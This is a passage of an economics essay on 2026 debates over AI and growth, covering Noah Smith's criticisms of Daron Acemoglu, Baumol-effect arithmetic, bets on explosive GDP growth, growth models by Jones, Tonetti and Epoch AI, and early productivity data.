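Smith's broader complaint is about Acemoglu's advice to the public. As Smith sees it, Acemoglu tells people not to worry about ageing, because automation will offset it by raising productivity and wages, but also to worry a lot about automation, because it lowers wages and adds little productivity. Smith cited two sources for the second view: the 2024 estimate and "Harms of AI", a 2021 paper that lists "inefficiently pushing down wages, and failing to improve worker productivity" among the possible harms.

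Cowen had asked Acemoglu about this a month earlier, in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)* (2026). Acemoglu agreed that the birth-rate paper was more optimistic than his work with Restrepo on robots, but said that both use the task-based model, in which automation can be good or bad. He said automation can be very important for growth where workers are scarce, but that no economic law guarantees a good result and societies can choose the wrong technology. He also said that automation reduces labour's share of income without necessarily reducing wages, and he attributed much of postwar American wage growth to new tasks.

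The papers support further replies that Acemoglu did not give in the interview. One is that they cover different things. The birth-rate paper covers all labour-saving technology over several decades, while the 2024 estimate covers ten years of AI. "Harms of AI" describes what may happen if companies stay on their current path and governments do not regulate them. AI could turn out worse than earlier machines without making the papers inconsistent.

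Automation that is nearly useless in one labour market can also be valuable in another where workers are scarce. In the earlier example of so-so automation, a machine costing $19 replaces a worker paid $20 and saves only $1. If a shortage of workers pushes pay up to $30, the machine saves $11, and the displaced worker will find another job more easily.

Smith also overstated what the paper says about wages. He wrote that its whole mechanism relies on automation raising them, but in the model automation makes younger workers less valuable to employers, and the gains go to older, skilled workers and the owners of capital. The American figures show how average wages changed where births were low, so they combine the effect of a scarcity of workers with that of the new machines. Still, the paper attributes the rise in average wages to labour-saving technology, so Smith had some reason to contrast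 it with the robot study, which found that wages fell.

His charge is strongest on productivity. The 15-point rise in TFP over 30 years is about 0.5 points a year, more than seven times the annual gain Acemoglu expects from AI. The birth-rate paper assumes that labour receives about 60% of income, so a 1% fall in the workforce directly lowers GDP by about 0.6%. On that basis, a 0.66% gain in TFP would offset the loss of about 1% of workers over a decade, or about 2% if firms also invest more. The paper cites projections that the populations of China, Japan and South Korea will shrink by 20% to 30% between 2023 and 2050, which is at least about 8% a decade.

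Acemoglu can hold both views if he expects technologies other than AI to provide most of the response to ageing, or if he expects scarcity to make AI much more useful than his 2024 inputs imply. He would then have less reason to reassure people about ageing while AI stays on its current path. He told Cowen that he is less worried about falling fertility than many people are, but the paper does not show that AI will respond as earlier technology did. The MIT Stone Center, which Acemoglu helps to lead, acknowledges in its summary that technology and investment may respond differently in the age of AI. Smith therefore found two public messages that need a better explanation of how they fit together, but not a logical contradiction.

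### Acemoglu's forecast in 2026

Acemoglu has softened his 2024 forecast without replacing it. In *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (June 2026), Lichtenberg reported that Acemoglu still expected total factor productivity to rise by about 0.55% over the next decade and AI to automate about 5% of tasks profitably. Acemoglu said that really large gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across nearly all kinds of thinking, and he doubted that it was near.

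By July he was conceding more. He told Cowen that AI models had improved faster than he expected when he wrote the paper, but that the applications ordinary businesses need had developed slowly. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, might speed that development up. He said that if he were writing the paper again, he would raise the numbers "a little bit, but not radically", though he gave no new figure. Cowen suggested that AI might add half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, as information technology did in the late 1990s. Acemoglu said that would be amazing and he wished it were so, but pointed out that two decades of investment had preceded the 1990s boom. He expected one or two very good years in an otherwise modest decade.

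That same month he told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI could "definitely" do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years. If he meant tasks that firms will find it profitable to automate, this is more than double the 4.6% in his 2024 paper. With the paper's average cost saving of 14.4%, TFP would rise by about 1.4% over the decade, still only 0.14 percentage points a year. If he meant tasks that AI will be capable of doing, 10% is not an increase, because the paper already put those at 20%.

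Acemoglu was also among more than 200 economists and AI researchers who signed a statement that month calling for action on AI's economic effects. According to the statement, AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Signing it shows that he takes seriously a possibility far outside his own estimate, though it does not commit him to expecting it. He continued to reject predictions that AI would take over half of entry-level jobs within a couple of years.

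### His defenders and the argument over steering AI

The Economist printed Acemoglu's reply on 21 August. Yıldız (2026), in *Daron Acemoğlu'ndan The Economist'e sert yanıt*, reported him as saying that if this was the best the magazine could do against 33 years of work, it was the critique that was unconvincing. He also mocked its use of anonymous economists talking over drinks, asking whether it would publish a letter claiming that most people admit after a few drinks that the magazine is no longer worth subscribing to.

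Some of Acemoglu's defenders thought the real dispute was about policy. An essay that the Dhaka Courier reprinted from Project Syndicate pointed out that The Economist's article began with his academic work and ended with his influence on AI. It concluded that the magazine was trying to weaken a leading advocate of AI that helps workers. That may explain why The Economist published the article, but it does not answer the criticisms, least of all Smith's, since he had said that Acemoglu was not discredited. Mindel (2026) defended Acemoglu in *Extraordinary Machine* but agreed that the data in his famous 2001 paper on institutions were poor. Even Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026), a defence from the left, called his proposals too vague.

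The Project Syndicate essay does describe some of those proposals. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson would tax labour and equipment equally, limit surveillance at work and fund technology that makes workers more capable. Equal taxation would work much like the wage subsidy Smith prefers. Acemoglu also told Cowen that he has never wanted a regulator to decide which AI is good for workers and forbid the rest. He would rather change what technology companies aim for, with public policy in a supporting role. That position partly answers Smith's old objection that nobody can predict what an invention will do to jobs, though funding particular kinds of AI would still require some prediction.

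In October Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI on Twitter, and Joshua Gans answered them and collected the exchange in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026). Acemoglu suggested that AI companies were creating "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence. He suspects that they train AI towards goals that nobody can fully specify, and that it will malfunction more often as people demand more of it. Gans replied that an AI could be both distorted and superintelligent, and that AI safety researchers had worried about exactly this for years.

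Gans and Acemoglu disagreed more sharply about the remedy. By Gans's account, Acemoglu wants to confine AI to safe uses. Gans objected that this would slow discovery and leave experiments to a few organisations. He argued that if governments had done this from the start, most people would not be using AI today. Like Smith, he would rather deal with problems as they appear. Acemoglu agreed that AI could be transformative, and argued that for this reason democratic institutions should decide its direction rather than leave it to experts.

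## Smith on how fast AI can make the economy grow, 2026

Smith gave his most direct answer about growth on the Justified Posteriors podcast, in the Empiricrafting interview where he also attacked *Power and Progress*. The interview dates from early 2026, when he announced it in *Roundup #78*, a Noahpinion post about newly revised job figures for 2025. When the hosts, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, asked how likely transformative AI was, Smith said 100%, because it was already here. Fradkin then narrowed the question to whether annual GDP growth would pass 20% at least once in the next 20 years, and Smith called that "unlikely due to various bottlenecks".

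The bottlenecks Smith named were mostly physical and legal. Much of what people consume is physical, so he thought AI could not raise GDP very far until someone built the equipment it needs to act on the physical world, and land-use rules slow building. AI might design a swarm of small robots that would make houses much cheaper, but regulators might not allow them. Governments might also keep AI out of much of healthcare and education. He thought even an infinite supply of films, apps and advice would be a fairly modest part of consumption.

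Fradkin asked whether the returns would be so high that someone would buy a huge tract of land in Africa and fill it with automated factories. Smith said that was probably right, but the owner would still have to get electricity and truck in parts, and a factory in Africa would not build him a house. He also agreed that AI could put factories in the Arctic or on the moon once automation was complete. Benzell suggested that AI might invent extraordinarily good medical treatments and personal services, which could take up a sizeable share of the economy. Smith agreed that this was possible but did not know whether it would be enough for 20% growth. He said he had no good idea what the numbers should be.

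These concessions leave a disagreement about timing. If full automation would remove the bottlenecks, Smith's answer holds only if automation takes more than 20 years or governments hold it back for that long. He gave no probability, and a single year of growth above 20% would prove him wrong. He does expect AI to matter for growth. Later in the interview he described it as humanity's attempt to escape stagnation as new ideas became harder to find and birth rates collapsed.

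### The Baumol effect in numbers

Smith also relied on the Baumol effect. An invented example shows how strongly slow-improving sectors can hold back growth. Suppose digital goods account for 10% of spending and their productivity doubles every year, while productivity elsewhere stays the same. The price of digital goods then halves each year relative to other prices.

The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch to goods that become cheaper. If it is 0.5, halving the price leads people to buy only about 41% more digital goods relative to everything else, so they spend less on them. If it is 2, they buy four times as much and spend more. Each year the ratio of digital to other spending changes by a factor of 2^(*σ* − 1), where *σ* is the elasticity. The growth rates below assume that workers can move freely between the two sectors.

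| Year | Digital share, *σ* = 0.5 | Growth of total output | Digital share, *σ* = 2 | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | – | 10% | – |
| 1 | 7.3% | 6.1% | 18.2% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 4.4% | 30.8% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 3.2% | 47.1% | 30.8% |

With the lower elasticity, the digital sector adds less to growth each year even though it keeps improving at the same pace. Total output can never rise more than about 23% above its starting level, however good digital goods become. With the higher elasticity, growth accelerates and passes 20% in the third year.

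Benzell's question of whether digital products could one day make up 99% of consumption was therefore a good one. Smith answered "maybe". The historical record favours the lower elasticity, because slow-improving sectors, perhaps including many services, have tended to take a growing share of the economy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones concluded that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, growth can remain steady even when automation is nearly complete. But past spending patterns may be a poor guide if AI creates products that people want far more than today's digital goods.

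### What investors expect

The hosts also raised with Smith an argument by the economist Basil Halperin and his co-authors about real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. If many people expected explosive growth, borrowers would have to offer savers more, and long-term rates would rise well before the growth arrived. Fear that AI will destroy the world should have the same effect, since there is little point in saving for a future that may not come. Rates had not risen sharply, so investors as a group did not seem to expect either outcome soon.

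Smith accepted that conclusion but not the reasoning, joking that "all propositions about real interest rates are wrong". He said that so many things affect rates that nobody can tell from their level what investors believe. He trusted share prices more, and took the high valuations of Nvidia and the AI companies as a clear bet on strong profits. But he thought their shares would have climbed further if investors expected 20% growth and expected these companies to capture much of it.

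The second condition is a big assumption, because the economy could grow very fast without enormous profits for Nvidia if competition passed most of the gains on to customers. Share prices also depend on interest rates, because a higher rate makes future profits worth less today. Smith therefore cannot avoid the problem of interpreting interest rates by looking at shares. Share prices and interest rates both reflect only what investors believe, and Smith pointed out that some researchers at the big AI companies expect far more growth than investors do.

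Interest rates became harder to interpret as a sign of expected growth during the year, because heavy corporate borrowing for AI can raise them whether or not anyone expects explosive growth. In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, Smith (2026) quotes the economist Paul Krugman as writing that corporate spending on AI was playing a major role in "soaring interest rates".

### A survey and a bet

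In *Roundup #80* in April, Smith discussed a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute of economists, AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. All four groups made similar forecasts of what AI would be able to do by 2030. In the "moderate" scenario, AI writes high-quality novels and completes coding tasks that would take a person five days. But only the AI experts expected growth to accelerate much in any scenario, and their highest forecast was 5.3%.

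The economists' reasons were close to Smith's own. They expected human labour to hold back some sectors, expected shortages of chips and energy, and noted that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Smith suspected another reason, that people in rich countries may be running out of things to want. In that case, even a "godlike AI" could create only limited value for them. He offered this as a possibility to think about further. It is not among the economists' reasons that he quoted, and the Baumol effect can slow growth even if people's wants are unlimited.

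A bet made that August concerned much faster growth. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, at any time before the end of 2033. Because growth is measured from the peak, a rebound from a deep recession does not count. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho took the other side at odds of 4 to 1, staking $240,000 against $60,000. By September the pot had grown to $425,000. The economist Alex Imas had joined Moll and Ho, and Albanie, Imas's colleague at Google DeepMind, had raised his stake.

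Smith (2026), in *Roundup #88*, called the bet "pretty epic" and saw it as an exaggerated version of the usual split between AI researchers and economists. He said those betting on fast growth were making "an even more extreme forecast" (15%) than the AI experts in the survey (5.3%). Neither this comparison nor his podcast answer commits him to a side, since the podcast question used a higher threshold and a longer period.

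The comparison also makes the fast-growth side look more extreme than it needs to be. At 4-to-1 odds, the bet is worth taking for anyone who thinks the chance of 15% growth is above 20%. Such a person could still think growth of 5% or less is the most likely outcome.

### The case for 4 to 5%

In September, Moll and Imas explained their side of the bet in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They wrote that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They regard 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they say they are not making a forecast. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested growth of 10 to 15% a year.

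They advise readers to think first about how rich people will be in 15 years, and then work out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time would take growth of 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This shows how much richer a forecast of double-digit growth implies people will become, but it is weaker as evidence that the forecast is wrong, because people judge what is plausible by a past in which machines could not do most human work.

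Moll and Imas agree that standard theory allows explosive growth once machines can replace workers. In their view, double-digit growth would require five things to happen together:

- Firms automate quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI produces, instead of on goods that need human contact, messy manual work or scarce materials.
- Customers have the money to buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
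- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research and makes technology itself improve explosively.

The first two cover most of what Smith said on the podcast. Erdil and Besiroglu showed with their example of cheap AI workers that the last is not strictly necessary. Moll and Imas have a stronger case for the first, because their claim covers only 10 to 15 years.

### Weak links and the speed of automation

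Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, has built a model of automation on the idea behind the Baumol effect. He compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Machines improve faster than people, so the tasks that still need people hold back total output. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his article in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, Jones (2026) argues that weak links delay the effects of AI but don't cancel them. US GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. He thinks growth could exceed 5% if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, but that this would take decades. Jones has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June as a paid employee of Anthropic, which approached him after he had finished the article.

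The 5% comes from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), which Jones wrote with Christopher Tonetti. They estimated how much automation contributed to past growth in important parts of the US economy, and found that the productivity of capital had grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than the other sources of productivity combined. On this account, automation raises productivity mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. They warned in their January draft that the numbers were very preliminary.

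To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up research, which in turn allows more automation. They ran the model once at the pace of automation seen across private business and once at the much faster pace of the computer industry. Dominic Coey objected in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised every building block, so the model is unlikely to change the minds of people who expect AI to be different. The objection is fair about the pace of automation, because even the faster version takes its pace from an industry's past, and the two camps disagree about whether the past is a guide.

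GATE, the Epoch AI model in which world output grows by 30% a year by 2035, supports the opposite view. In the model, annual growth can exceed 20% once AI has automated just 30% of economically useful tasks, and it passes 30% when the share reaches roughly 50 to 70%. The size of the effect surprised Epoch AI's own researchers, who also considered one of the model's default results, 23% growth in 2027, extremely unlikely.

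The invented example above helps explain how an economy can have weak links and still grow very fast. If the elasticity stays at 0.5 and machines make some tasks practically free, total output is multiplied by 1/(1 − *f*)², where *f* is the share of spending that had gone to those tasks. Automating 10% of the economy raises output by 23%, automating 30% doubles it, and automating 90% multiplies it by a hundred. Each further task automated adds more output than the one before, because fewer bottlenecks remain.

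The growth rate then depends on how long the automation takes. If output doubles over four years, the economy grows almost 20% a year, but if the doubling takes 20 years, it grows less than 4% a year. The bottlenecks Smith describes, such as building permits and medical regulation, affect this pace, but he has not estimated by how much.

### The intelligence-explosion debate

Automating AI research might speed everything up through an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself and each improvement makes the next one come faster. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) wrote in November that he had become "increasingly skeptical" that an intelligence explosion was the right thing to discuss about AI safety. He was questioning the terms of the debate, which is different from predicting that AI will fail to improve itself.

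The post's more specific arguments against an imminent explosion come from other people. Ramez Naam, who had written a guest post for Noahpinion in September, argued that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process and that progress showed no sign of accelerating. He also expected diminishing returns, with each gain in AI's abilities speeding up research by less and further progress taking exponentially more money and computing power. Luis Garicano and Imas agreed about diminishing returns but found that progress had accelerated, at a rising cost per step.

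On the other side, the evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's internal research and guessed that AI caused most of a recent acceleration there, perhaps 80%. Smith cautioned that METR used non-public data, so readers have to guess how far to trust the result. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI research resembles mathematics because in both fields AI can practise on problems whose answers are easy to check. In mathematics, he said, AI went within a few years from failing at four-digit addition to solving, in 88 hours, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous unsolved questions.

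If Patel is right, AI could become far more capable within a few years. Smith's podcast answer implies that GDP would still lag, because even a brilliant AI would need planning permission to build a house and trial results to sell a medicine. But AI might find ways to shorten those delays, as the hosts suggested and Smith partly conceded.

### What has reached the economy so far

Smith doubts that growth will explode, but he disputes the view that AI has brought little benefit. Krugman wrote in September that AI does nothing for most Americans and creates few jobs, pointing out that business construction had been flat despite the AI boom. Smith replied in October that employment is a better measure of construction jobs than spending. Construction employment has risen since late 2022, both in total and as a share of the workforce, even though the government has been deporting construction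 workers. The trades that data centres need have gained the most jobs. Smith also accused Krugman of ignoring benefits to public finances, the wider economy and consumers.

The construction figures are more useful for answering Krugman's point about jobs than for judging growth. Total construction employment includes work on homes and roads, so the gains in data-centre trades are the stronger evidence. But those jobs come from building AI facilities, so they would exist for a while even if the finished data centres made nobody more productive.

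Erik Brynjolfsson, a co-author of the customer service experiment that Acemoglu used, estimated that US productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. His estimate followed a revision that removed about 403,000 jobs from the 2025 payroll figures while GDP stayed strong, which meant that fewer people had produced the same output. If AI had caused all of the 1.3-point difference, it would have added more to productivity in one year than it would add to GDP in ten years under Acemoglu's basic estimate.

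Smith concluded "We don't know" in *Roundup #78* and quoted the economist Martha Gimbel to explain why. Quarterly productivity figures fluctuate, and she put the average over several quarters at 2.2%. Brynjolfsson had combined revised job figures with GDP figures that were still awaiting revision, in a year when firms' reactions to trade policy had distorted GDP. Immigration policy may also have raised the average, because output per worker rises when low-productivity workers leave the workforce, even if no remaining worker becomes more productive. Much of the increase also seemed to come from heavier investment. Gimbel saw people investing in AI, which is different from becoming more productive by using it.

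A low figure would not have been conclusive either. New technology often reduces productivity at first, while firms spend time and money reorganising around it, and raises it later. Economists call this pattern the J-curve. Brynjolfsson believes the United States has reached the rising part. In a January post that Smith quoted, Imas thought the gains found in studies of individual tasks had not yet shown up convincingly in national statistics.

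Evidence from firms supports Imas's caution. Smith cited a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which more than 80% of firms reported that AI had affected neither employment nor productivity over three years. If the same was true across the American economy and firms were of equal size, the remaining fifth would have needed gains of at least 6.5% in 2025 alone to account for the extra 1.3 points. Another study he cited found that European firms adopting AI had raised labour productivity by 4% on average.
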